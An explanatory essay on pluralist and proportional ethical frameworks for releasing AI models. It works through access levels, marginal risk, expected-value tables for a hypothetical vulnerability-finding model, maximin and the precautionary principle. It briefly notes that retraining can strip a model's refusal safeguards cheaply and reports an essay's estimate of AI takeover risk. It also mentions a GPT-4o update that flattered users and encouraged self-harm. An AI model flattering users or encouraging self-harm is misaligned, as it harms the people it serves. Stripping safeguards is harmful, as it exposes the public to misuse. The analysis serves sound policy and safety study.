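# Pluralist and Proportional Ethical Frameworks for Deciding Whether to Release AI Models

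## What a release decision involves

A release decision is a developer's choice about who outside the organisation may use an AI model, and on what terms. The model is stored as files of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training has adjusted so that software using them can write text, draw pictures or repair code. The developer can keep the files private, let others use the model through its servers, or post the files online for anyone to download. It also has to decide whether to disclose research findings, methods or security vulnerabilities, and to whom. These choices become moral problems when the same model or finding could do both great good and great harm.

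Some philosophers, called monists, think there is a single fundamental moral principle or value, while pluralists think there are several. A pluralist framework for release is meant to combine these into something a developer could follow. A proportional framework also requires that a risk or restriction be no greater than its purpose justifies. Whether a restriction is excessive depends partly on what else the developer could have done, so the range of options comes first.

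### From internal use to open weights

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels of access after looking at how developers had released their systems between 2018 and 2022. Five of them describe what outsiders can do with a model:

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; only the developer's own staff use the model | DeepMind's Gopher | Nothing to withdraw |
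| Hosted | Send requests through a website or app | Midjourney | Yes |
| Programming interface (API) | Connect their own software to the developer's service | GPT-3, at its launch | Yes |
| Downloadable (open weights) | Run, study and modify the model on their own machines | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 | No |
| Fully open | All of that, with the training data and code as well | BLOOM | No |

The remaining level is staged release, in which the developer releases a model in steps and uses the time between them to watch for misuse and study possible harms, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. Staged release describes the timing of a release, since at each step the model is also at one of the other levels in the table.

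People often call downloadable models "open source". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead uses "open-weight" for most of them, because their developers withhold the training code and data. The missing code and data matter less for misuse than one might expect, since the weights alone are enough to run and modify the model.

A developer that hosts its model can also choose who uses it. Under vetted access, only people or organisations the developer has approved may use the service, and the developer monitors their use.

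Each of these arrangements combines three choices: what the developer releases, when, and to whom. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) calls these content, timing and distribution. Besides the model itself, Solaiman counts as content the material that helps outsiders judge its risks, such as documentation and test results, and the material that would help them build a copy, such as training code and settings. A developer can publish some of this and withhold the rest. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published a report of more than 200 pages on its new model Claude Mythos Preview without putting the model on general sale, which it had never done before, according to its *System Card* (2026). Anthropic also staggered access to the model. Its staff began using an early version on 24 February, after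 a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour, and a group of outside partners got access in April.

Content can also vary with the recipient. In June Anthropic launched two forms of the same underlying model. Fable 5, which has safeguards, went to the public, and Mythos 5, which has some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI had set up something similar in May, when *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of a specialised security model. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes three tiers: the public model with its usual restrictions, a version with looser filters for defensive work, and one with the fewest restrictions for authorised penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent.

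### What a developer can take back

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can openly release a closed model later but cannot reverse an open release. Every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can watch for abuse, limit usage, cut off an account, improve the safeguards or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes these controls and notes that the developer loses all of them over each downloaded copy. Anyone with a copy can retrain it, connect it to other tools and pass it on without the developer's knowledge.

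The holder can also remove the model's safeguards. Filters outside the model are trivial to disable. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes the model itself, but further training can undo this. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, observe that even when a model resists thousands of steps of such retraining, the attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

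Two of OpenAI's releases show how publishing a model's weights limits what a developer can do later. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI had published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, and people were downloading it more than three million times a month. If testers had found the same fault in that model, the company could have posted a corrected version and asked everyone to switch, but it could not have forced them to.

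A much larger withdrawal came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban included the company's own non-citizen employees. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026); the company disabled both models for all customers that day. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. So a developer can withdraw and later restore a service that hundreds of millions of people use.

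The episode also shows a drawback of controlling access to a hosted model. Anthropic disputed the grounds for the order, but its customers still lost the models. Anyone with downloaded weights would have been able to keep working. Such control is useful against criminals, but it leaves every honest user dependent on the company and on any government that can give it orders. Tse and colleagues count avoiding this dependence among the benefits of open weights, along with independent checks on developers' claims, research that needs direct access to the parameters, and use in places where sensitive data must stay on site.

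The contrast needs some qualification. After a hosted service closes, its users still remember what they learned from it, and any security flaws they found through it are still known. Hosted weights can also leak. Stability AI meant to open its image generator Stable Diffusion gradually, but according to Solaiman, the weights were out 12 days after the hosted version appeared. Publishing a very large model, meanwhile, does not immediately make it usable by everyone. Tse and colleagues note that running and retraining the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which for now concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. But computing gets cheaper, and the weights stay published.

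### Dual use

The phrase "dual use" comes from export control, where it referred to goods with both civilian and military uses. Hähnel (2024), in *Conceptualizing dual use*, finds four definitions in use, including this older one, a detailed legal one in European Union export law, and a broader one covering any technology that can serve good or bad purposes. The broader definition suits AI models better because they can be misused in ways that aren't military, such as helping a criminal empty a hospital's bank account.

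Almost anything is dual-use in that sense, kitchen knives included, so the label alone does not reveal a moral problem. The philosopher Thomas Douglas asks what has to be added. His starting example is a scientist in 2030 who discovers a cheap way to make synthetic viruses on obsolete laboratory machines. Publishing would bring new treatments within reach of poor countries. Every major terrorist group also owns one of those machines, and a single malevolent user could make enough vaccine-resistant smallpox to devastate humanity. In Douglas, in *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem*, a dual-use problem exists when four things are true:

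1. Someone must choose between two or more courses of action that will affect whether a scientific output (a piece of knowledge, say, or a technology) comes into being or spreads.
2. People could use that output well or badly.
3. There is a trade-off, because whichever course makes the good use likelier than it would be under some alternative makes the bad use likelier too.
4. Given the trade-off, and any other moral considerations that bear on the choice, it is unclear which course would be right.

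The fourth condition deliberately includes "other considerations". For example, a scientist may have promised to publish, or may think knowledge is worth having regardless of how people use it, and a government deciding whether to censor a journal has to consider freedom of speech.

The words "two or more" in the first condition are also deliberate. A sensible person choosing between publishing and suppressing work looks for a third option, such as publishing part of it or restricting who receives it, and Douglas agrees that one should look. A choice among more than two options is not strictly a dilemma, but it can still be difficult. If each option that helps good users more also helps bad users more, adding options only gives the chooser more ways to make the same trade-off.

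In practice, one option may be better than another on both counts, and the chooser can then discard the worse one. But unless a single option beats all the others on both counts, the chooser still faces a trade-off between those that remain.

### A model that finds software flaws

An imaginary case makes this easier to follow. A laboratory has trained a model that reads the code of a program and finds security flaws nobody knew about. The people who maintain the program could use the model to find the flaws and repair them. An attacker could use it to find the same flaws and break in. The laboratory has three options:

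- It can publish the weights. Every maintainer in the world could then check their own software, including volunteers the laboratory has never heard of, and so could any criminal group with enough computing power.
- It can give vetted access. Organisations that look after important software would use the model on the laboratory's servers, under supervision. Some attackers might slip through the vetting, and many deserving defenders would never get in.
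- It can withhold the model. Nobody outside gains a tool, and the flaws stay where they are until somebody else finds them.

The laboratory does not know how soon others will build an equally capable model, or how much its own model would add to what attackers can already do (the marginal risk of release). It must also decide whether and how to disclose each software flaw the model finds during the laboratory's tests. Well-meaning security researchers usually tell the software's maintainers privately first, so that the flaw can be fixed before attackers learn of it.

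According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The company judged that the skills that made the model valuable for defence could also speed up attacks if everyone had them, so it limited access to vetted users. KIOS's radio report *How AI is getting better at finding security holes* (2026) put the number of companies and organisations with access at around 50. An alternative is to release a model publicly with filters meant to help defenders and refuse attackers. Such filters exist but are clumsy because, as The Decoder's report on OpenAI's tiers explains, a researcher who needs to reproduce a known flaw to patch it makes a request that sounds like a hacker's.

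### Openness and prudence

Whittlestone and Ovadya found the same conflict inside one ethical code, the *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The declaration came out of public deliberation among citizens, experts and officials. Its principle of democratic participation states that AI research "should remain open and accessible to all", but its principle of prudence states that it is prudent to restrict open access and public dissemination when misuse of a system is highly probable and endangers public health or safety.

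Whittlestone and Ovadya's quotation of the second clause omits its last three words, "to its algorithm". Even with those words included, a laboratory would struggle to publish its research while withholding the algorithm. The declaration's glossary defines an algorithm as a method of solving a problem, and in AI research the method is usually what the paper is about. The declaration's introduction ranks no principle above another and calls for interpreting them so that they do not conflict, without specifying which should take priority when they do. The prudence clause applies only to probable misuse, so it does not cover a small chance of a catastrophe.

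Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest that much of the disagreement among informed people comes from different beliefs about risks, efficacy and future needs. On risks, one person worries mainly about criminals using the flaw-finding model, another about a few rich companies deciding who may have such tools. Efficacy means whether withholding a model would work. If a rival will publish an equivalent next month, withholding may achieve little, although even a month can be valuable if defenders spend it patching. As for future needs, someone who expects much more dangerous systems soon has a reason to build careful release habits now, even for models that hardly need them. That expectation was more speculative in 2019 than it is after Mythos Preview.

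Whittlestone and Ovadya did not survey anyone to test this hypothesis about the debate, but it is useful because evidence can change beliefs about risks and efficacy. They acknowledge, however, that some researchers value openness for its own sake and would object to restrictions whatever the evidence showed, and that some trade-offs will remain even once the facts are clearer. To decide in those cases, the laboratory needs a view about what makes an action right, and moral philosophy offers three main kinds of answer.

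Consequentialism is the view that an act is right if and only if its consequences are at least as good as those of any alternative. Since nobody knows the consequences in advance, many consequentialists judge an act by its expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The laboratory would choose whichever of publishing, vetting and withholding has the highest expected value.

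Duty-based ethics, or deontology, is the view that some acts are required or forbidden for reasons other than their consequences. The laboratory might have a duty not to hand weapons to people who will misuse them, and another to share what it knows with people in danger. Many deontologists regard such duties as pro tanto, meaning they always count but a stronger duty can outweigh them.

Virtue ethics explains right action in terms of good character and practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation requires. Virtue ethicists would ask what an honest, courageous and responsible researcher would do with the flaw-finding model, and from what motives. They would also ask how releasing or withholding models year after year would shape the character of the laboratory and its people.

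## Expected harms and benefits

Consequentialists who judge acts by expected value have the most explicit method for choosing between publishing, vetting and withholding. Douglas breaks it into five steps:

1. List the possible outcomes of each course of action.
2. Combine these outcomes into possible states of the world. (Two events that may or may not happen make four states.)
3. Estimate the value and the probability of every state.
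4. For each course of action, multiply the value of each state by its probability and add up the results.
5. Choose the course of action with the highest total.

Douglas's worked example is a scientist who could look for a way to make an influenza virus spread through the air between people. He supposes that the project has a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives and a 5% chance of helping terrorists kill 100,000 people. He also supposes that nobody else would do the research, so neither event can happen if the scientist abandons it, and the value of abandoning it is zero.

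| State of the world | Value (lives) | Probability | Value × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, no attack | 5,000 | 0.475 | 2,375 |
| Attack, no vaccine | −100,000 | 0.025 | −2,500 |
| Vaccine and attack | −95,000 | 0.025 | −2,375 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.475 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **−2,500** |

The project would lead to a net loss of 2,500 lives on average, so under the procedure it should be abandoned, even though the vaccine is ten times as likely as the attack. If the probability of the attack were below 2.5%, the project would save more lives than it lost on average.

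### What would happen anyway

The zero in this example is unrealistic. As Douglas points out, somebody else may well produce the same knowledge, so a scientist who goes ahead is usually replacing one gamble with another. The difference between the two gambles is what matters, and the harmful part of that difference is the marginal risk.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) define the marginal risk of open weights as how much they increase the risk of intentional misuse compared with closed models or older technology, such as web search. They propose estimating it in six steps. The analyst describes the threat and who would carry it out, then the risk that already exists, then the existing defences. The analyst then presents the evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easy it would be to build new defences, and states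 the assumptions behind the assessment. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

They also tried the method on two kinds of misuse. They rated the marginal risk from finding software flaws automatically as low, because attackers already had free tools and defenders could use the new models too. They rated the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people as considerable. Open image models let people with no particular skill make such pictures of someone they knew, many of the models could run on a phone or laptop, and victims had already suffered.

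The low rating for software flaws is now out of date. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no criminals who had successfully used an open model to exploit such flaws, and they assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Mythos Preview's ability to find and exploit flaws casts doubt on that assumption.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) defines marginal risks and benefits more narrowly. A risk or benefit is marginal only if it is greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater for large general-purpose models than for smaller models or other technology, and greater than what already published weights bring. The agency concluded that the evidence showed neither that restrictions were warranted nor that they never would be, and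 it recommended monitoring. It also noted that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so the evidence for withholding a model may emerge only after its release.

Benefits that would occur anyway also have to be subtracted, which people who say "someone else will publish it anyway" tend to forget. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a rival will publish an equivalent model tomorrow, whatever our imaginary laboratory does with its flaw-finding model. The laboratory's choice then matters only in the other 20% of cases. The expected benefit and expected harm of publishing both shrink to a fifth, so the ranking of the laboratory's options doesn't change. The rival is therefore a reason to think that the decision matters less, but not a reason to publish.

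Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, think researchers should disregard what a rival might do and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If two laboratories hold the same dangerous model and each publishes because it expects the other to, each may have judged its own contribution correctly, yet together they have caused a harm that both could have avoided. Douglas's procedure would not prevent this if applied to one laboratory at a time, but a consequentialist could apply it to the policy that both laboratories follow.

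A similar difficulty arises over time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers compare their models with various baselines, including human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and their competitors' models. If each model only has to be not much more dangerous than the last, the total risk can climb without anyone noticing. Ten releases that each add an independent 0.5% chance of catastrophe create a combined chance of 4.9%. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns about this kind of accumulation, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open-weight release against the previous one a slippery slope, since nobody can withdraw the earlier models.

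This baseline has been changing quickly. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in August 2025, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. A developer that used gpt-oss-120b as the baseline for a similar model would find almost no marginal risk in publishing the new model.

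A rising total risk isn't necessarily a mistake. If each of the ten releases brought enough benefit, all ten would pass an expected-value test, and releasing them might be right. Developers go wrong when they use marginal risk as a pass mark, approving each model that adds little risk without adding up the total. The NTIA says that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute one more. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend should change their threshold for release. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their six steps cannot settle a release decision, because the steps include no way of weighing risks against benefits and leave out the downsides of not releasing.

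### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Publishing research can help both the people who want to misuse a technology and the people trying to stop them. Shevlane and Dafoe ask which group it helps more. Among attackers, publication most helps those who can apply the research but could not have done it themselves or got the knowledge elsewhere. Which attackers these are depends on what the researchers publish. Code is especially useful to less skilled attackers, and trained weights are especially useful to those who cannot afford the training.

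The benefit to defenders depends on whether they already knew of the problem, how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. The last two factors are favorable for software flaws. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically.

Weaknesses in other fields can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Shevlane and Dafoe think that misuse of AI is often as hard to remedy, or harder. For example, criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise one another by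 voice, which no software patch can change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more to help misuse than to prevent it in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. This conclusion covers only the effects on security, and they say that the other benefits of publishing may still be larger.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, expected the balance between attackers and defenders to shift further towards attackers as open models became more capable. This is partly because nobody can stop someone with a copy of a model from removing its safeguards or ignoring its updates. Attackers also learn of exploits they would not easily have found otherwise, and flaws in a model are slow to research and hard to fix.

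The flaw-finding model can help both maintainers and attackers. Every flaw it finds is an ordinary software bug that somebody can patch, but maintainers have to deal with all of them, while an attacker needs only one that is still unpatched. It therefore matters a great deal who gets the model first. If maintainers have it for three months before anyone else, they can fix the worst flaws, and publishing the weights afterwards helps attackers less.

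### The flaw-finding model in numbers

Suppose that publishing the weights of this model would bring benefits worth $900 million and add a probability *p* of an attack costing $30,000 million. Vetted access would bring $500 million and add only a tenth of the probability. Withholding the model is the baseline and counts as zero. In millions of dollars, the expected values are:

- open weights: 900 − 30,000*p*
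- vetted access: 500 − 3,000*p*
- withholding: 0

| *p* | Open weights | Vetted access | Withholding | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 750 | 485 | 0 | Open weights |
| 2% | 300 | 440 | 0 | Vetted access |
| 5% | −600 | 350 | 0 | Vetted access |
| 20% | −5,100 | −100 | 0 | Withholding |

Open weights and vetted access are equally good when *p* is about 1.5%, because the extra benefit of openness, 400, then equals its extra expected loss, 27,000*p*. Vetted access is better than withholding until *p* reaches about 17%.

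So the laboratory needs to know whether *p* is above or below 1.5%, but not its exact value. It also needs to know how good its vetting is. If vetting only halved the probability of an attack, vetted access would be the best option only when *p* was between about 2.7% and 3.3%. Outside that narrow range, it would be better to publish or to withhold.

### How far estimates diverge

The best-known attempt to put numbers on dangerous research suggests that a laboratory may not be able to tell which side of 1.5% it is on. It concerned gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more contagious or more deadly. Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, reports the dispute. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby used infection records from high-containment laboratories. They estimated that each laboratory had between a 0.01% and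 a 0.1% chance per year of starting a pandemic, which would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. They put the expected toll at between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year. (Both ends of that range use the higher probability. With the lower one, the bottom would be 200.)

The virologist Ron Fouchier, who had done some of the most controversial experiments, started from the same data but allowed for the special precautions in his own laboratory. He concluded that the laboratory would cause a pandemic once every 33 billion years. His estimate is lower than the others' by a factor of at least three million, whereas a factor of four was enough to change the answer in the example of the flaw-finding model. Part of the gap is legitimate, since he was describing one unusually careful laboratory and they were describing laboratories in general, but Lipsitch and Inglesby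 disputed his figure too.

And these were accidents, for which records exist. Estimates of deliberate misuse depend on what malevolent people will decide to do, and Selgelid doubts that anyone can predict this with confidence.

Uncertainty of this kind is one of four practical objections that Douglas considers. Another is that no single scale measures everything that matters. Counting dollars or lives saved, for example, leaves out lost privacy and how fairly the gains and losses are distributed. He answers both objections by saying that decision-makers should calculate with the best scale and estimates they have, treat the result as an imperfect indicator, and depart from it when something it leaves out seems important enough.

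The first of the two remaining objections is that the people doing the calculation may be biased. People exaggerate dangers they can easily picture, underrate harms to very large numbers of people, and favour their own interests, which for a developer may include large revenues. Douglas replies that experts who rely on intuition are biased too, and that writing the numbers down makes bias easier to see and correct. The second objection is that the calculation may take more time and expertise than it is worth. In that case, researchers could follow a simple rule, such as ignoring misuse unless there is a clear and present risk of it, and leave hard cases to a committee.

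Douglas's replies about bias and cost rest on a distinction consequentialists have long drawn between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. The criterion is what makes an act right, and the procedure is how someone decides what to do. Someone can believe that the right release decision is the one with the highest expected value, but that developers should not try to calculate expected value because they would do it badly. Developers might come closer to the right decisions by following a rule. On this view, expected value is still the standard for choosing between rules.

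The distinction is sound, but it is less useful to the laboratory than to the theory. Somebody still has to estimate expected values to find out whether a rule tends to pick the options with the highest ones, and those estimates were already in doubt. Douglas himself says that the position he ends up defending bears little resemblance to the procedure he started with.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes cost–benefit analysis as poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty. It mentions a method from climate and disaster planning called robust decision-making, which tests each option across many plausible futures. In the flaw-finding model, for example, raising *p* from 0.5% to 5% reduces the value of vetted access only from 485 to 350, but reduces the value of open weights from 750 to −600. A laboratory that doesn't know where *p* falls in that range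 might reasonably choose vetted access without settling on a best guess. However, the method is largely untested for frontier AI, and someone still has to decide which futures are plausible.

### Risk aversion and the worst case

Better estimates would not satisfy everyone, because some people object to maximising expected value even when the probabilities are known. Selgelid imagines a bet on one roll of a die. The player loses $100,000 on a six and wins $20,001 on any other number. The expected gain is 83 cents, but almost nobody would play if they could lose their house. Being risk averse means giving up some expected value to avoid outcomes like that.

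Douglas thinks that risk aversion, if justified, can go into the same sum as an extra weight on bad outcomes. He suggests a similar adjustment for the difference between causing a harm and enabling someone else to cause it. For the flaw-finding model at a *p* of 0.5%, open weights score 750 and vetted access scores 485. If losses count double, open weights still score higher, by 600 to 470. If they count triple, vetted access scores higher, by 455 to 450. With this method, the laboratory at least has to state how risk averse it is, though the formula doesn't determine how risk averse it should be.

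In another of Selgelid's examples, the option with the highest expected value is not the safest. A government must decide whether to allow gain-of-function research on bird flu. Without the research, there is a 10% chance that a natural pandemic kills 100 million people, so the expected number of deaths is 10 million. The research has a 50% chance of producing control measures that would cut the toll of such a pandemic to 40 million, which lowers expected deaths by 3 million. But it also creates a 1.1% chance that an accident or an attack starts a pandemic, in the worst case with a virus that kills 2.5 billion people. These risks add 2.66 million expected deaths. The total with the research is 9.66 million, slightly lower than without it.

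The research therefore saves 340,000 lives in expectation, but it also makes possible a catastrophe 25 times as deadly as any that could happen without it. The expected benefit would disappear if accidents and attacks were 13% more likely than assumed, and nobody can estimate such probabilities that precisely.

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In this example, it rules out the research, because the worst outcome is 2.5 billion deaths with the research and 100 million without it. Some philosophers recommend maximin especially when the probabilities are unknown.

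But maximin ignores how likely the worst outcome is and what must be given up to avoid it. For the flaw-finding model, the worst outcome of publishing the weights is an attack after the benefits have arrived, worth 900 − 30,000, or −29,100. For vetted access it is 500 − 30,000, or −29,500. Maximin therefore ranks vetted access below publishing, even though vetting makes the attack ten times less likely. Withholding ranks first only because the example set its value at zero. In reality, an attacker might find the same flaws by other means and do the same damage. The worst outcome of withholding would then be −30,000, and publishing would rank first.

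Selgelid, whose own framework weighs eight considerations, does not think any such rule is correct in every case. He suggests that avoiding the worst outcome should count for more when the stakes are high, and that expected value should count for more when the stakes are low or the same gamble is repeated many times. Publishing model weights that could help cause a catastrophe is a high-stakes gamble. Developers also release models repeatedly, which favors expected value, but the argument from repetition assumes that those taking the gamble survive their losses.

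### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle began in environmental policy, and its versions differ so much that people who argue about it are often arguing about different rules. A weak version appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Applied to AI, it would stop a developer from ignoring a danger merely because nobody has proved it, though it would not necessarily stop the release.

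The strongest version of the precautionary principle says that we should not take actions that pose serious dangers, even when we don't know how likely the dangers are. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that this is incoherent, because any course of action can lead to serious dangers. The principle forbids growing genetically modified crops because they might do unforeseen damage, but it also forbids not growing them because they might prevent famines. The same problem arises with a model that finds software flaws. If the laboratory publishes it, attackers might use it against hospitals, and if the laboratory withholds it, the flaws in the hospitals' software remain for someone else to find. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers more than others.

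He prefers a version limited to catastrophes that are sufficiently likely. It needs one threshold for how bad an outcome must be and another for how probable, and what it forbids depends mostly on where these are set. In Selgelid's bird flu example, a rule against any option with more than a 1% chance of killing 100 million people or more forbids both doing the research, where the chance is 5.7%, and doing without it, where the chance is 10%. If the thresholds are a billion deaths and 0.05%, the rule forbids only the research. If they are a billion deaths and 1%, it forbids neither.

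The philosopher Steve Clarke, whose criticisms Selgelid also reports, asks whether the principle is meant to replace cost–benefit analysis or supplement it. If it replaces the analysis, people who follow it will ignore the benefits they give up by being careful, and they will often get contradictory advice. If it only supplements the analysis, its defenders have to show what the analysis left out, since a competent one already includes serious but uncertain dangers. This is a fair challenge to the principle as a separate rule. The weak version still seems useful to me as a reminder, because people do leave out dangers they can't quantify.

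### Two arguments about open weights

Two essays from 2025 apply this kind of reasoning to open weights. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt (2025) considers models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimates that publishing the weights of such models would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world in which only closed models with good safeguards had this ability, but he calls the estimate very uncertain. Most of these deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic. COVID-19 killed about 30 million people, and he thinks open weights would raise the chance of something similar by somewhat more than 0.1% a year. Multiplying 30 million by 0.1% gives 30,000 deaths a year, so the rest must come from the "somewhat more" and from the possibility of much deadlier pandemics.

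Greenblatt values each life at $1 million to $10 million, to allow for wider economic damage, which gives a yearly cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion. He doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large. If these were the only considerations, he would consider the releases harmful on balance.

He reaches the opposite conclusion because he sees a larger danger, that AI systems will eventually take control from humanity. He puts the chance of this at roughly 30%, and expects perhaps 20% of people to die from this and other causes. Open weights could reduce the danger by letting researchers outside the companies study the models' internals and retrain them freely, and by showing the public what AI can do. He thinks this benefit probably outweighs the deaths from biological weapons.

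Twenty per cent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion, so a year of open releases would offset its 100,000 deaths if it reduced that expected toll by one part in 16,000. Nobody can measure an effect so small or be sure of its direction, and an equally small effect the other way would double the expected deaths from the releases. Greenblatt mentions that open weights may help outsiders to make AI more capable, which he thinks is probably bad. A commenter on the essay objected that safety researchers had hardly used the largest open models and mostly worked with small ones. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was quite uncertain.

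His recommendations are more cautious than his result. He declines to campaign for such releases, since they would cause many expected deaths in exchange for a quite uncertain reduction in a later risk. He also advises people who worry mainly about AI takeover not to campaign against them. In any case, he says, companies should keep the safety commitments they have made, test their models properly, remove virology from the training data and press for better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. He adds that the case for open weights would be much weaker if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models, which is an argument for vetted access.

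Greenblatt's conclusion applies only to models within a certain range of abilities. He expected open weights to become harmful once models could significantly speed up AI research, for instance by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or could copy themselves and survive on their own. He thought the same was probably true of models that could speed up research into new biological weapons. His 2025 argument is therefore not a general defence of publishing the most capable models of late 2026.

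*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues against precaution more directly. It notes that OpenAI approved its open model partly because the model was weaker than the best closed ones, and that Meta had begun to talk about keeping its most capable models closed. If this becomes the norm, the commentary argues, everyone who needs the best AI will have to rent it from a few companies, without being able to inspect it, adapt it or keep their data private. It concludes that governments should permit powerful open models by default. They should restrict a model only if it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce, and only if the evidence meets a minimum level of confidence. In the meantime, they could require independent testing before release and a documented decision.

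Keeping models closed has real downsides, and a laboratory that ignores them is miscalculating. The commentary's demand for confident evidence is harder to accept, because it applies to the harms of openness but not to the benefits, which are also forecasts. As the NTIA saw, the evidence may also not exist until after the release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem the "evidence dilemma", because policymakers may impose useless rules if they act early and allow serious harm if they wait. The commentary's evidence is also dated. It said that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, but less than a year later Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of what it could do for attackers.

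Publishing weights is irreversible, which is also a reason for caution even without risk aversion or a precautionary principle. Suppose the laboratory thinks that *p* is equally likely to be 0.5% or 3.5%. The average is 2%, at which publishing now is worth 300 and permanent vetted access is worth 440. But the laboratory could start with vetted access, find out which figure is right, and publish only if it is the lower one. That plan is worth 750 if *p* is 0.5% and 395 if it is 3.5%, or 572.5 on average. The extra 132.5 over permanent vetted access is the value of keeping the choice open. This value shrinks if the trial takes so long that maintainers outside the scheme go without the model for a year, and it vanishes if the trial cannot show which figure is right.

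## Duties not to enable harm and rights to knowledge

If the damage and its probability are the same, an expected-value calculation gives the same score to a laboratory that breaks into a hospital's computers and to one whose published model lets a criminal do so. Most people would judge the first laboratory more harshly. Deontologists think this judgment is right, because how someone is connected to a harm matters as well as how large and likely it is.

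Douglas concedes that his procedure leaves this out. In Rappert and Selgelid's collection *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), where the procedure appeared, he mentions three reasons a scientist might give for discounting the misuse of their research: they only allowed it, they did not intend it, and it required someone else's wrongdoing. An AI developer could give the same reasons.

The duties that bear on release can conflict. Developers should not harm people or help others to harm them, and they should warn people of dangers they know about. They should also share knowledge that others need, and governments should respect researchers' freedom to pursue it. In 2005 the InterAcademy Panel, a network of science academies, issued a statement on the duties to avoid harm, which academies in more than 60 countries endorsed. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function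 research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, the statement says that scientists have an obligation to do no harm and should always consider the reasonably foreseeable consequences of their work. It also says that a good conscience does not justify ignoring possible misuse.

### Causing, allowing and enabling

Suppose a laboratory has a model that can find software flaws, and someone shuts down a hospital by exploiting a flaw in its software. If the laboratory's own staff carried out the attack, the laboratory caused the harm. If criminals used the model to find the flaw, the laboratory enabled the harm. If the laboratory kept the model to itself and criminals found the flaw on their own, it at most allowed a harm that it could have prevented.

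In another chapter of the collection, the philosopher Suzanne Uniacke gives examples of both allowing and enabling harm. In one, the Gestapo threatens to torture a hostage unless someone reveals where a Jewish family is hiding. A person who refuses can foresee the torture and could prevent it, but has not given the Gestapo the means to carry it out. In the other, someone becomes a bartender, knowing that despite all due care they will almost certainly one day serve a customer who then drives drunk and may kill somebody. Here the bartender does supply the means. Uniacke thinks this example is closer to dual use, and it fits a developer with millions of users fairly well.

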